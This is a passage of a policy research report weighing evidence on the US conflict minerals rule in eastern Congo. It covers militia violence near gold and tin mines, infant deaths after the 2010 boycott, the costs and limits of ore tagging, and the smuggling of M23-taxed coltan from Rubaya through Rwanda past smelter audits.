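The harm appears to be concentrated in the main gold districts. The average effect comes from the main calculation, which assumes that every additional gold mine adds the same amount of violence. When Rockmore and colleagues instead sorted areas into four groups by number of gold mines, they found a clear effect only in the group with the most. There, the chance of a violent event rose by about 31 percentage points more than in targeted areas without gold mines. The other three groups showed small increases that could easily be due to chance. In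 Stoop and colleagues' data, the top quarter begins at 68 mines, so an area with 48 may have seen little change.

The finding that gold areas became more violent is more robust than the 69% figure. It holds when the analysis stops at 2016, excludes a major new source of conflict reports, or allows each area its own long-term trend. It weakens when the analysis counts violent events instead of recording whether any occurred. One common type of model still shows an increase around gold mines, but another shows none.

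### Conflicting results for 3T mines

Rockmore and colleagues conclude that the law had no measurable effect in territories with 3T mines, but their tables are less clear. They write that violent events were more likely in targeted areas with the fewest and the most 3T mines, yet the coefficients for those two groups are negative (−0.176 and −0.140, both statistically significant), which means that violence was less likely.

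The totals are slightly negative for areas without gold mines, even after adding the general increase of 0.111 for targeted areas in this version of the model. The most likely explanation is a mistake in the text, though the signs in the table could be wrong. If the table is right, Rockmore and colleagues have some evidence of the improvement that Baik and colleagues reported.

This is not strong evidence that the law helped. The two middle groups showed no clear change, and there is no obvious reason why the law would help places with very few or very many 3T mines but not places in between. The fairest reading is that the law's effect at 3T mines is unclear, not that there was none.

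The text and tables are also inconsistent on the number of violent events. The authors write that the law did not produce a statistically significant increase in targeted areas generally, but their table shows a rate 2.5 times as high, marked as highly significant. These discrepancies in a working paper are a reason to rely more on the direction of its findings than on their size.

GAO reached much the same conclusions in its 2024 report. It found that the disclosure rule had not reduced violence in eastern Congo, that violence had spread around artisanal gold mines, and that there was probably no effect in neighbouring countries. The SEC disagreed with some of the findings and questioned parts of the method. GAO made adjustments and said these did not materially change the results.

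GAO's analysis of Congo should not count as a sixth study, because it covers the same months as Rockmore and colleagues' paper and uses nearly the same model, and one of the paper's authors, Ryan Vaughan, has worked at GAO. GAO's separate analysis of neighbouring countries does add evidence. Between 2004 and August 2015, violence there changed about as much as in other poor countries not covered by the law, which is consistent with Bloem's finding of no overall effect across all the covered countries.

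### Why Baik and Rockmore disagree

The main reason is when they start measuring the law's effect. Baik and colleagues start in 2015 because companies first filed reports in 2014, and most could not yet say where their metals came from. The US government also had no list of the world's processing plants until 2014. If the rule works through disclosure, it is reasonable to look for an effect only once the reports contain useful information.

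Rockmore and colleagues measure the rule's effects from July 2010 because buyers and officials reacted long before the first filings. Kabila's mining ban began that September. In 2011, two industry coalitions whose members included Apple, Dell, HP and Microsoft announced that they had stopped buying from smelters that could not show their minerals had no links to the conflict. Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin, then stopped buying there. In Rockmore and colleagues' data, the gap between targeted and other areas opens after July 2010 and does not visibly jump in 2014.

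The date from which a study measures the law's effect can reverse the result. Imagine that armed men attacked a territory in 10% of months before 2010, in 20% from 2011 to 2014 and in 15% after that, while nothing changed elsewhere. A researcher who measured the effect from 2010 would conclude that the law made things worse, while one who measured it from 2015, with data going back only to 2010, would conclude that it helped. Baik and colleagues' main data begin in 2010, so nearly all of their "before" period comes after the law had passed. They repeated the Africa-wide test with data going back to 2007 and report that it supported their assumptions, which answers part of the objection.

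The 2010 date is better for judging whether Congress did more good than harm. The boycott and the mining ban were early consequences of the law, or at least of the campaign behind it, and a later start omits those years, which were the worst. The later date is useful for the narrower question of whether things improved once companies had audits and filings in place.

A second difference is how observers recorded the violence. The Kivu Security Tracker, a project that mapped attacks in eastern Congo, began work in 2017 and soon became a major source for ACLED. Events that only the tracker recorded made up 6% of ACLED's violent events in eastern Congo in 2017 and 38% in 2018. Some of the apparent rise in violence in those years may therefore reflect better reporting. Rockmore and colleagues raise this as a problem for the study by Baik and colleagues, whose data run to 2019.

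The criticism is fair, but it does not explain the disagreement very well. The tracker is named after the Kivu provinces, where every territory is in the targeted group, so better reporting there should make the law look more harmful. That reporting could not easily produce an apparent fall in conflict around 3T mines unless the tracker missed those areas. When Rockmore and colleagues removed events that only the tracker had recorded, their estimate for gold mines barely changed.

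If militias moved into the comparison areas, the law could look more effective than it was in both studies. Baik and colleagues reduce this problem in their Africa-wide test by treating the squares next to a mine as part of the mining area, but militias can travel beyond those squares.

*The Impact of Dodd-Frank and the Huawei Shock on DRC Tin Exports* (2025) raises a similar objection about trade. After the rule, Congo's tin exports shifted from a range of buyers led by China almost entirely to certified smelting centres such as Malaysia and Thailand. The paper argues that such a large change leaves no stable comparison group, so it estimates each period separately. It studies exports, not violence, but it shows how a law can affect places and firms that researchers would like to treat as unaffected.

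### Why armed groups turned to gold and looting

Parker and Vadheim give the most detailed explanation of why the law might have backfired. In an early draft, *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2014), they compare armed groups to a mafia that controls a neighbourhood. Before the law, armed men controlled or regularly visited about half of the mapped mines, usually to collect taxes. At one site, 12 soldiers charged everyone 500 to 1,000 Congolese francs to enter. At another, armed men took 500 francs from each miner on Thursdays and Fridays.

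This was extortion, and the men enforced it with beatings. But a group that expects to tax the same miners next week has a reason to leave them something and to keep other armed groups away. The economist Mancur Olson called such a ruler a stationary bandit, as opposed to a roving bandit, who takes what he can and leaves. Parker and Vadheim note that Sánchez de la Sierra, who studied taxation by armed groups in eastern Congo, uses the same comparison.

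In Parker and Vadheim's account, an armed group can stay at a mine and tax it, roam the countryside and loot, or fight another group for a better mine. The law made taxing 3T mines much less profitable because buyers disappeared, and the Chinese companies that kept buying paid up to 80% less. A militia at a tin mine therefore had less to lose by leaving. Parker and Vadheim predicted that looting would increase first, near the 3T mines, and that fighting over gold mines would follow.

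Stoop and colleagues' results broadly fit that order. Looting rose sharply across the targeted area up to 2012. The general increase had faded by 2015, but battles in gold areas remained more frequent.

Gold escaped the pressure because even very small amounts are valuable and easy to smuggle. Tin and tantalum ore is bulky and comes with waste rock, which can help identify where it was mined. Most Congolese gold also goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, where the SEC's rule does not apply. A gold mine is not necessarily easier for a militia to tax, because miners can hide gold from a militia as easily as a smuggler can hide it from customs, but the important difference after 2010 was that gold still had buyers.

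A rising gold price could have attracted armed groups even without the law. The inflation-adjusted price rose from $326 an ounce in 2004 to $1,160 in 2015. Stoop et al. and Rockmore et al. both adjust for world prices and for the number of mines in each territory, so price alone is unlikely to explain the results.

Unemployment is another possible cause. Bloem found that the number of workers at targeted mines fell by about half after the law, while armed groups became only slightly less likely to be there. Men without work have less to lose by joining a militia or turning to robbery. Parker and Vadheim doubt that this is the main explanation, because it does not explain why attacks on civilians rose more than battles, or why battles increased only in gold areas. Both explanations could be true, but the studies cannot show how much each contributed.

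Armed groups also had income that no mineral rule could cover. Stoop and colleagues cite United Nations reports that some groups turned to charcoal, cannabis and palm oil after the law. According to GAO, UN investigators reported in 2022 that M23 was earning an average of $27,000 a month by taxing people who carried goods through one border crossing into Uganda. Experts told GAO they would not expect the SEC's rule alone to reduce violence much, because land disputes, ethnic tensions, corruption and interference by neighbouring countries also drive the fighting.

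Hanai (2021) makes a similar point about the mineral trade itself. According to *Price Responses of Rwandan Tungsten Exports under Conflict Minerals Regulation* (2026), Hanai argues that regulation changed how companies and armed groups behaved but left in place the mechanisms that connect the trade to the conflict.

### Limits of the evidence

None of these studies isolates the effect of the SEC's rule. Researchers define the targeted area largely by where Kabila banned mining, and the ban, the industry boycott and the disclosure rule all affected much the same places. The estimates therefore measure the combined effect of everything that began around 2010. Parker and Vadheim think the ban was probably a response to the US law, but some scholars suspect that Kabila's government wanted to bring unlicensed miners under control and clear them from industrial concessions. A disclosure rule without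 a boycott or a ban might have caused less harm, but these data cannot show how much less.

Improvements at 3T mines may have other causes too. One expert told GAO that security improved partly because companies had turned some artisanal sites into industrial mines, with guards and support from the army and mining police. Traceability schemes were also spreading, though the law helped create demand for them.

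The M23 rebellion of 2012 affects the comparisons inside Congo as well as Bloem's. The models control for events that affected all of eastern Congo equally, but not for a war in one targeted province. The rebellion could therefore inflate the estimated increase in violence across the targeted area. It is less likely to explain why violence increased most where there were many gold mines.

The studies mostly measure whether an attack happened, counting a massacre the same as a minor raid, so they cannot show whether the law changed the number of people killed. ACLED also includes only events that someone reported, so it may miss robberies at remote mines.

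The studies cannot separate tantalum from tin, which is their most serious gap for AI hardware. About three quarters of the 3T mines in Stoop and colleagues' data produced mainly tin, and fewer than a fifth produced mainly coltan. Tantalum was also a minor source of money for armed groups when Congress acted. The Enough Project, which campaigned for the law, estimated that these groups earned $12 million from tantalum in 2008, compared with $115 million from tin and $50 million from gold. Results for 3T mines therefore mostly reflect tin and may not hold for coltan, which is far more valuable to armed groups now that prices have risen and rebels hold Rubaya.

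Rockmore and colleagues end their analysis in December 2022 because the Kivu Security Tracker then stopped supplying reports, which makes later ACLED figures for Congo hard to compare with earlier ones. Their data therefore cover only about the first year of M23's return, before it captured the coltan mines.

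## Effects on mining communities: income, infant deaths and armed men at mines

The US law hurt mining communities at first. Buyers left, miners lost income, and more infants probably died in villages near the affected mines. Armed men later became less common at mines in eastern Congo, but the evidence that tagging ore caused this is weak.

### The boycott of 2010 and 2011

In 2010 almost no mine in eastern Congo had a system to show buyers where its ore came from. Avoiding the region was cheaper and safer for companies facing the new disclosure rule.

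Kabila's mining ban came first and covered North Kivu, South Kivu and Maniema. A week after the announcement, the mines minister said it applied only to 3T ores, but many people remained unsure whether they could dig gold. *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights* (Parker, Foltz and Elsea, 2016) reports that official 3T exports from the area fell to zero. The electronics industry's boycott took hold on 1 April 2011, just after the ban ended, so most legal buyers stayed away.

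World tin prices were rising at the time, so miners in these provinces missed a boom. Katanga, a southern province outside the ban, exported more tin and made up part of the loss. Satellite images suggest that mining itself slowed and did not just shift to smuggling. Parker and colleagues report that forest clearing slowed around 3T mines in the targeted area, but not around gold mines or around 3T mines elsewhere.

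Between 710,000 and 860,000 people mined by hand in the five eastern provinces in 2007. Nobody counted how many lost their work, but Bloem found that the workforce at targeted mines fell by about half.

Early work on traceability did little to help the Kalimbi tin mine in South Kivu. In June 2010, a month before the US law passed, the tin industry began testing ITSCI there, a traceability scheme in which state agents seal sacks of ore with tags. ITSCI (2026) describes a "two-year embargo" that followed, which it attributes mainly to the unintended consequences of the law, the smelter audits that came with it, and the departure of buyers who could not meet the audit requirements. Large-scale tagging in the province began only in October 2012.

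### Infant deaths near the mines

Parker and colleagues tested whether the boycott harmed children. They used a national health survey from 2013–14, in which interviewers asked women when their children were born and when any had died. The data cover 7,697 infants born in 201 villages in eastern Congo from 2007 to 2012. Only 23 of these villages were both inside the targeted area and within 20 kilometres of a 3T mine.

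Inside the targeted area, infant deaths near 3T mines rose by 26 per 1,000 births relative to villages farther from the mines. Outside the area, where miners could still sell at rising world prices, they fell by 60 per 1,000 relative to other villages. The difference between these two changes is 86 per 1,000. Before the law, 60 of every 1,000 infants in the affected villages died before their first birthday. The paper's main result is a 143% increase in that rate, from 60 to 146 per 1,000.

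That result is probably too high. Most of the 86 comes from the improvement outside the targeted area, and the calculation assumes that villages inside it would have improved just as much. But their death rate started at 60 per 1,000, so a fall of 60 would have left almost no infant deaths, in a country where 78 of every 1,000 infants died in 2013. Parker and colleagues also report a smaller rise of 43%, from 60 to about 86 per 1,000, based on the comparison inside the targeted area. This is a safer estimate of the extra deaths, although it leaves out whatever families would have gained from high tin prices.

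The pattern fits a boycott better than a general decline in eastern Congo. Parker and colleagues found no increase in infant deaths near gold mines, which kept their buyers, and the effect weakened with distance from the 3T mines. The effect also appeared near 3T mines where no armed group had been present, so some of the bereaved families had probably lived off ore that funded no armed group. The main weakness is the small number of affected villages. When the researchers allowed for shocks that villages in the same territory might share, two of their six estimates lost statistical significance.

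They suggest that families could no longer afford as much health care. Between 2007 and 2013, the share of mothers in eastern Congo who slept under a bed net, which protects against malaria, rose from 19% to 58%. In the affected villages, use in 2013 was 18 percentage points lower than expected from the comparison villages, and prenatal care also lagged.

This part of the evidence is weaker because the two survey rounds visited different villages, while some of the mortality estimates compare births to the same mother before and after the law. The survey also did not measure income directly. Families may have had less money, or traders may have stopped bringing medical goods to places that no longer sold ore.

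More fighting does not explain the deaths, since accounting for violence near each village barely changed the estimate. Parker and colleagues also calculated how large a drop in violence would have offset the boycott's effect on infant deaths. Each violent event near a village in a baby's first year was associated with 0.74 extra deaths per 1,000. Offsetting 86 deaths per 1,000 would have required preventing 116 events, and only 29 infants in the data had lived near that many. Offsetting 26 deaths per 1,000 would have required preventing about 35, still seven times what the average infant experienced.

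### Armed men at tagged and untagged mines

The best evidence of benefit comes from IPIS, whose field teams asked at each mine whether soldiers, militias or armed criminals were making money from it. IPIS's *Mapping artisanal mining areas and mineral supply chains in eastern DR Congo* (2019) compares mines in ITSCI, mines that government-led inspection teams had validated as "green", and mines in neither programme. Many mines belonged to both of the first two groups.

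| Mines with armed interference | 2015 | 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|
| ITSCI mines | 0% (0 of 94) | 8% (20 of 265) |
| Mines validated green | 3% (2 of 69) | 13% (22 of 174) |
| 3T mines in neither programme | 29% (42 of 143) | 39% (33 of 84) |
| All 3T mines | 17% (43 of 251) | 16% (59 of 372) |
| Other mines, nearly all gold | 53% (274 of 521) | 42% (142 of 339) |

The last row comes from subtracting the 3T mines from IPIS's totals for all mines.

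In 2016–18, armed men profited from 8% of ITSCI mines and 39% of 3T mines in neither programme. However, IPIS warns that the programmes often chose mines because armed men were already absent. They also favoured mines that were easy to reach. Nearly half the mines outside ITSCI were more than two hours' walk from a road, compared with a quarter of those inside it. Militias interfered at 22% of mines that remote, but at 4% of mines that a car or motorbike could reach.

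Following the same mines over time removes some of this bias. IPIS visited 66 mines in both periods that belonged to ITSCI by 2018. It found armed interference at five in 2015 and three in 2016–18. With numbers this small, the improvement could easily be chance. The apparent rise at ITSCI mines in the table is misleading because the scheme had begun admitting mines in more dangerous areas.

A larger set of 233 mines, first visited in 2013–14, shows a clearer fall, with interference at 3T mines dropping from 33% to 14%. But subtracting those mines from the total shows that interference also dropped at the others, from 46% to 31%, though ITSCI does not tag gold. The extra improvement at 3T mines was about four percentage points. IPIS concluded that the programmes very likely had a substantial positive effect, but acknowledged that its sample probably exaggerated the effect. The figures support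 the more modest conclusion that security at mines improved generally in these years and that tagging may have helped somewhat.

ITSCI makes the much stronger claim that violence fell by 60% between 2012 and 2022 in the areas it monitored in Congo. The figure comes from preliminary findings by a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles. ITSCI had not published the full study by May 2026, so outsiders could not check how the study accounted for safer mines being selected for monitoring.

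Armed men who left the pits did not always stop taking money from miners. Around Itebero, in North Kivu, soldiers largely gave up direct control once the mines had passed inspection, but they came back on monthly patrols and collected payments through the mine bosses, who charged the miners for them. The army was also present at almost half the roadblocks that IPIS mapped in eastern Congo. Tagging reaches only a minority of miners, since 85% of the miners at the 829 mines IPIS surveyed between 2021 and 2023 were digging gold.

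### The campaigners and their critics

In 2014 the Enough Project, which had campaigned for the law, reported that armed groups and the army were no longer present at 67% of the 3T mines surveyed. Similarly, IPIS found no interference at 51 of the 76 3T mines (67%) in its data for 2013–14.

The 67% alone is not evidence that the law worked. According to Parker and colleagues, 34% of the 3T mines in the targeted area had an armed presence in the maps IPIS made before the law took effect, so 66% were already free of one. There may have been more progress than these figures show, because the early maps missed many remote mines, where armed men are more common.

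Campaigners also said that the law had helped cut armed groups' profits from 3T minerals by 65% within two years. A fall of that size is plausible, because most buyers had left and the rest paid less. But these minerals were only one source of armed groups' income, and miners' earnings from the same trade fell too.

In September 2014, 70 academics, Congolese activists, members of parliament and others signed *An Open Letter* (2014), which accused the conflict minerals campaign of misunderstanding the war. They argued that minerals help to sustain the fighting but do not cause it, and that armed groups have other income. IPIS's later maps broadly support them, showing that several areas where armed men routinely taxed mines had seen little fighting and that some of the worst fighting took place far from any mine. But the studies of violence around gold mines suggest that the signatories somewhat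 underrated minerals as a reason to fight.

The signatories also wrote that tagging and inspections had reached only a small fraction of mines, leaving the rest to smuggle their minerals or close. This was a fair criticism in 2014, but ITSCI has since grown to 1,693 mines in Congo. Their statement that miners had lost their jobs is well supported. They also wrote that some former miners had joined militias for quick cash. This is plausible given the rise in violence, but they gave no numbers, and none of the main studies measured recruitment.

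The campaigners replied in October with the Enough Project's *Open Letter on Conflict Minerals* (2014). Its 31 signatories complained that the critics lacked evidence for several core claims, which was true of the claim about militias. But they agreed with the critics that miners needed help the US law did not provide. They conceded that the law was "incomplete" by itself and asked for programmes to give miners other ways to earn a living.

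### Who pays for the tags

Companies near the mines pay for almost all of the tagging. A levy on ore brought ITSCI $7.5 million in 2025, about 90% of its funding. The levy averaged $336 a tonne on exports of 22,433 tonnes. Manufacturers and other companies further down the chain paid $42,249 in fees, about 0.5% of the funding, and two of them also gave donations.

The OECD's *Costs and Value of Due Diligence* notes that exporters cannot easily recover the levy from their customers. But they can pay less to the traders who bring them ore, and those traders can pay less to the miners. Schleper et al. (2022) found that schemes for sharing the costs of due diligence often assume that producers will earn the money back later, but that producers of conflict minerals often do not.

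ITSCI's cost has drawn open complaints. SMB, then Congo's biggest coltan miner, gave notice that it was leaving the scheme because of "higher and higher costs", according to Engineering News' *Congolese mining company leaves ITSCI certification scheme over cost*. The head of Rwanda's mining association put the charge at $130 to $180 a tonne. IPIS found that miners at ITSCI mines were paid an average of $5.35 a kilo for tin in 2016–18. Such a charge would have taken 2% to 3% of that price, and less than 1% of the price they were paid for coltan.

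Miners also lose money in other ways. At Nzibira, a trading town in South Kivu, traders had to pay the state mining service 30 cents a kilo before they could move tin ore to the provincial capital. They paid more at roadblocks on the way. Some state agents sold the tags or asked for a payment to attach them.

The largest losses probably come from having only one buyer. Traceability requires ore to follow an approved route, and whoever controls the route can probably control the price. In one concession in South Kivu, the trading house AMUR had the sole right to buy ore. Miners there reported in early 2018 that it paid $3.75 to $5.50 a kilo for ore that other traders would secretly buy for $8 to $9. IPIS found similar monopolies in several areas, including at many ITSCI mines, although most mines still had a choice of buyers.

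Congolese law requires artisanal miners to join a cooperative, which could bargain for better prices. But IPIS found that local strongmen often ran the cooperatives. Mineral traders profit when miners accept low prices, yet IPIS cites a study of nine cooperatives in South Kivu in which six had a trader as president.

Tagged ore once sold for much more than untagged ore. According to a US State Department official cited in Engineering News' *Tin miners getting twice the price for certified DRC ore*, miners in a South Kivu scheme received $4 a kilo for tin ore, against $2 for uncertified ore. That gap may reflect how badly the boycott had hurt miners outside the scheme rather than how well the scheme paid. By 2016–18 the gap had nearly closed. ITSCI mines received $5.35 on average and other mines $4.92, and part of the remaining difference reflects shorter routes to market. IPIS suggests that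 untagged ore kept its price because much of it ended up in tagged supply chains.

### What support for miners might have changed

Nobody tested a compensation programme alongside the boycott. The critics wanted Congress to restore support measures from a 2009 draft of the law, and Parker and colleagues suggested health care and income aid for families near the mines. Free bed nets would have been an obvious first step and would probably have prevented some of the shortfall in the affected villages, since research elsewhere in Africa shows that families buy far fewer nets when the price rises.

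Katanga's experience hints at how continued access to legal buyers could have helped the Kivus. ITSCI began work in Katanga in 2011 with support from Motorola Solutions and AVX, a capacitor maker. Exports grew, and infant deaths fell near 3T mines outside the targeted area, which excluded most of the province. These improvements cannot all be attributed to tagging, because Katanga was more peaceful than the Kivus and never came under Kabila's ban. Still, miners in the Kivus would probably have suffered less if buyers had waited for tagging to begin there before refusing their ore.

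Buyers have since paid for some support, including a project against child labour around Manono, in the former Katanga, which Microsoft and Boeing funded in 2015 and 2016. ITSCI reports that the project contributed to an 89% fall in the number of children working in the mining areas, but gives no comparison with areas outside the project.

Manufacturers could also take over paying the levy. If the whole 2025 levy went back to the 88,367 miners ITSCI says it supports, each would gain about $85 a year. Miners could gain more from competition between buyers. At the prices reported in the AMUR concession, they lost at least $2.50 on every kilo they sold to the monopoly, several times the current levy.

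## Coltan from Rubaya: how smuggled ore passed tags and smelter audits

Coltan that finances a rebel army has reached the world market despite tags and smelter audits. The clearest case is Rubaya, a group of hand-dug mines in North Kivu that produces about 15% of the world's tantalum. M23, a rebel group backed by Rwanda, captured the mines in April 2024 and has taxed their coltan since. Most of the ore has gone to Rwanda, where exporters sell it as Rwandan. The eight smelters that processed most of Rwanda's coltan all passed their audits.

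Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. The *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2024), written by UN investigators who report to the Security Council, covers the mines, the taxes and the route to the border. *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), by the campaign group Global Witness, traces the ore from the border to the smelters, using customs data and interviews with more than 70 people. Its evidence about who bought the ore comes largely from anonymous smugglers, and most of the companies that replied deny the allegations.

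### How much M23 earns

ITSCI stopped tagging ore at Rubaya in December 2023, as armed groups were fighting over the area. It resumed briefly in April 2024, but M23 took the mines on 30 April and ITSCI suspended its work again on 8 May. No ore mined there since then should have a tag.

M23 set up a mining "ministry", which sells yearly permits to diggers for $25 and to traders for $250. About 10,000 people work in the pits, which M23 fighters patrol to make sure that diggers sell only to approved traders. The fighters detain people who break the rules. According to the UN Group of Experts, M23 also doubled diggers' wages, which persuaded most of them to stay.

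This looks much like the stationary bandit in Parker and Vadheim's account, who leaves miners enough to keep them working. But M23 also forced local people to widen the roads for its ore trucks, and a miner told Global Witness that anyone who defies its orders is beaten and fined. Children work in the mines, where at least four landslides have killed people since the takeover. In a statement carried in allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), Amnesty International argues that the plunder of gold and coltan by M23 and Rwanda may amount to the war crime of pillage.

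The UN experts estimate that M23 controls the trade in about 120 tonnes of coltan a month and collects at least $800,000 a month in tax on it. Global Witness repeats the $800,000 figure but also reports, citing a single interview, that traders pay $4 a kilo to M23 and $3 to the Rwandan government. At $4 a kilo, 120 tonnes would bring in only $480,000 a month.

The other $3 a kilo explains the gap. The UN Group of Experts put M23's tax on coltan at $7 a kilo, which comes to $840,000 on 120 tonnes. The two investigations agree on what traders pay but disagree on who receives it. The UN version is better supported, since the experts require at least three independent sources for a finding. They also put the tax on tin ore at $4 a kilo, so the interviewee may have confused the two taxes. But if Rwanda receives $3 a kilo, M23's income from the coltan tax is closer to $500,000 a month than $800,000.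 Permits add little, because $25 a year from 10,000 diggers is about $21,000 a month.

An earlier UN estimate was much lower. In September 2024, the Security Council heard that M23 was making about $300,000 a month from the area (Banchereau, 2024, *Rebel group in Congo generates $300,000 monthly in seized mining area*). The head of the UN mission in Congo put output at 100 tonnes a month at the time, which implies a tax of only $3 a kilo.

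The figure of 120 tonnes a month is also an estimate. Witnesses saw two convoys a week leave Rubaya, each with four or five vehicles that could carry up to five tonnes apiece. Full loads would total roughly 170 to 220 tonnes a month, so the experts' figure allows for partly empty vehicles. It is also consistent with Rubaya's 15% share of world supply. If a quarter to a third of the ore's weight is tantalum, 120 tonnes of ore a month would contain 360 to 480 tonnes of the metal a year, or 14% to 19% of Friedline's estimate of world output.

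M23 has since gained more mines. In September 2025 it captured the trading town of Nzibira. By late that year its territory produced about half of South Kivu's coltan and tin ore and over two thirds of the province's tungsten ore, according to the United Nations (2025).

### Across the border

In 2024 the convoys took a long loop through rebel territory to Kibumba, near the border, where trucks from Rwanda collected the ore. M23 captured Goma in January 2025, and much of the coltan now crosses the border there in daylight. Traders show M23 a tax receipt at roadblocks and again at the crossing. Global Witness watched Rwandan officials record coltan arriving from Congo, and found no evidence that Rwanda had confiscated any in two years. *Violence for Sale* (Behalal, 2026) describes coltan as Rwanda's "de facto reward" in the conflict.

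Most of the ore goes to Kigali, Rwanda's capital, where exporters often mix it with Rwandan coltan. Rwanda's official coltan exports rose from 1,046 tonnes in 2021 to 2,743 tonnes in 2025. The government attributes its exports to domestic mining. Engineering News' *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at 'unprecedented levels', UN says* reports that government spokesperson Yolande Makolo told Bloomberg that Rwanda has a "regulated and formalized mining sector" and has invested in processing. But the article also reports that UN experts found Rwanda had inflated its production figures to hide the smuggling. A government agency claimed that the country mines 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes of 3T ore a year, but Rwanda's own statistics institute contradicts that figure.

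ITSCI told Global Witness that it doubts the figure of 120 tonnes of smuggled coltan a month. At that rate, about 960 tonnes would have entered Rwanda between May and December 2024, yet Rwanda's exports of tagged coltan rose by only about 300 tonnes that year. Global Witness replies that smuggling was already high in 2023, so the increase in exports does not measure the total amount smuggled.

Import records also weaken ITSCI's objection. China recorded importing 715 tonnes more coltan from Rwanda in 2024 than in 2023. All countries together recorded importing over 2,900 tonnes, at least 500 more than Rwanda reported exporting, so some coltan probably left Rwanda without appearing in its export figures. Part of China's increase may be ore that used to go elsewhere, since a smelter in Thailand stopped buying from Rwanda at the end of 2023. The estimate of 120 tonnes could still be too high,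 but the small rise in tagged exports doesn't show that it is.

### How smuggled ore got tags

In Rwanda, officials from the state mining board are supposed to attach an ITSCI tag to each sack of ore, with a number that links it to a mine in the scheme's records. The system depends on those officials knowing where the ore was dug and recording it honestly.

Four traders told Global Witness that the Rubaya coltan they sold to ITSCI members received tags. In at least two cases the buyers attached the tags themselves. One smuggler said the mining authorities would bring as many tags as he needed, and another trader collected them at Kibumba, on the Congolese side of the border. Of the 2,384 tonnes of coltan that Rwanda officially exported in 2024, 2,354 had ITSCI tags. If much of that coltan was Congolese, as the trade figures suggest, then much of the tagged ore was too.

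In 2025, ITSCI recorded 70 incidents in which tags were misused or mines reported implausible output. Since 2024 it has suspended or expelled six coltan exporters, though it soon reinstated two. ITSCI told Global Witness that these measures show the system is working. It also said that it warns members about high risks and collects extra data at mines.

Suspensions show that someone is checking, but ITSCI depends on a levy on every tagged tonne. It therefore earns money from smuggled ore that gets tagged and loses money when it expels an exporter. Global Witness recommends separating ITSCI's due diligence from its members' interests.

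Suspended exporters could also turn to Better Mining, a competing scheme run by the consultancy SLR. Philbert Trading Minerals joined in November 2025, the month ITSCI suspended it. Space Mining had joined in March 2025, seven months before its own suspension. Traders told Global Witness that both companies bought Rubaya coltan while working with Better Mining. A third exporter, Sunrise Metal Company, stopped exporting after ITSCI suspended it in April 2025. A new company with the same address then began selling to three of Sunrise's customers and joined Better Mining that month.

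Better Mining denies tagging conflict coltan. It says that it controls who receives tags, monitors sites and has outside auditors, and that Global Witness has not shown that any such ore entered its system. It also says it has given Sunrise no tags and has not decided whether to admit it. Outsiders can hardly check these claims, because Better Mining does not publish its members or the risks it finds. ITSCI publishes both, which is partly why Global Witness could say more about ITSCI's failures.

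### From exporters to smelters

Seven companies exported almost 85% of Rwanda's coltan between January 2023 and September 2025. Global Witness reports direct evidence that five of them bought ore from Rubaya. An employee of one, Kanzamin, confirmed the purchases and said the company had set up a small laboratory in Rubaya to test the ore. Another, Boss Mining Solution, exported at least 150 tonnes worth $6.6 million in 2024, according to Miningmx's *UN names Rwandan firm in Congo mineral trafficking*. At that price, $44 a kilo, a tax of $7 a kilo takes about 16%. The UN experts also named Boss Mining as a buyer of smuggled ore. Eddy Habimana, who runs and partly owns the company, told Reuters that everything it buys complies with international guidelines.

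The exporters mostly sell to trading companies in places such as Dubai, Hong Kong and Luxembourg, and these companies sell the ore to smelters. Some traders have the same owners or directors as the exporters that supply them. Global Witness suspects that these traders exist mainly to obscure where the ore came from.

The best-documented route runs through African Panther Resources, a Rwandan exporter. Five smugglers said they had sold it coltan from Rubaya. Nearly all of African Panther's exports went to Traxys, a large Luxembourg trader. Customs records show that in August and September 2024 Traxys sent the Chinese smelter Jiujiang Tanbre coltan that may have come from Rwanda. Traxys confirms buying from African Panther but says it traced the ore to particular Rwandan mines and that the ore's mineral make-up differed from that of Congolese ore. Traxys stopped buying tantalum from Rwanda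 in May 2025. African Panther has previously denied buying conflict coltan.

Global Witness concludes that at least four smelters probably processed conflict coltan.

| Smelter | Link reported by Global Witness | Smelter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Jiujiang Tanbre, China | African Panther's ore, through Traxys; probably also Sunrise's | Denies it and cites due diligence in line with OECD guidance |
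| Ningxia Orient, China | Sunrise's ore | Denies it on the same grounds |
| Jiujiang Jinxin, China | Possibly ore from Boss Mining and Sunrise | Denies it on the same grounds |
| Ulba, Kazakhstan | Ore from East Rise, a Hong Kong trader that the US later sanctioned | Confirms the purchases but denies a link to conflict; stopped buying in the region in May 2024 |

The evidence against Sunrise is weaker than the evidence against the other exporters. Global Witness lists it among the five exporters with direct evidence against them, but elsewhere writes only that it suspects Sunrise of buying conflict minerals. When a researcher posing as a Rubaya trader offered to sell it coltan, Sunrise agreed to buy and offered help with crossing the border. This shows that Sunrise was willing to buy and probably had experience doing so, but it doesn't show a completed purchase. The weakness matters because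 Sunrise is the only link given for Ningxia Orient, which probably supplies most of the Chinese tantalum sold to the United States.

The case against Ulba mostly concerns the period before M23 controlled Rubaya. Ulba says it stopped buying in May 2024. If so, little or none of its ore can have come from Rubaya under M23, though other armed groups were raiding the mines in 2023.

### Why all eight smelters passed

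RMAP, the audit run by the Responsible Minerals Initiative, examines how a smelter vets its suppliers by checking its policies, records and risk assessments. If the smelter buys from a high-risk area, it must also assess whether the mines named in its paperwork could plausibly have produced the ore, and the auditor reviews that assessment. The auditor does not independently establish where the ore was mined. A smelter with orderly files and convincing tags can therefore pass even if its ore came from Rubaya.

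Two of the eight passes are less troubling than the rest. The audit of Hengyang King Xing, a Chinese smelter, covered a period before M23 took the mines, and Taniobis, in Thailand, had stopped buying from Congo and Rwanda by then. The other six audits covered at least part of the period after the takeover, when the UN had already reported armed groups at Rubaya and smuggling into Rwanda.

Two of those six smelters, Jiujiang Jinxin and Ximei Resources, appear to have avoided the stricter checks. RMAP's reports indicate that neither bought from high-risk areas, but trade data show that both bought coltan from Rwanda during the audited period.

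RMI says the claim that its audits cannot ensure conflict-free smelters is unfounded. It told Global Witness that ore can take a long time to reach a smelter, more than a year in at least one case, so auditors may not examine shipments from 2024 and 2025 until 2026. It gives the same explanation for the two smelters classed as low-risk. It also says much of the evidence predates the escalation of the war.

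The delay is a reasonable explanation for some shipments, and the 2026 audits will show how much it explains. RMI would not identify the shipment that spent a year in storage. When the delayed ore is audited, the auditor will still be relying on the same tags and on one smelter's records.

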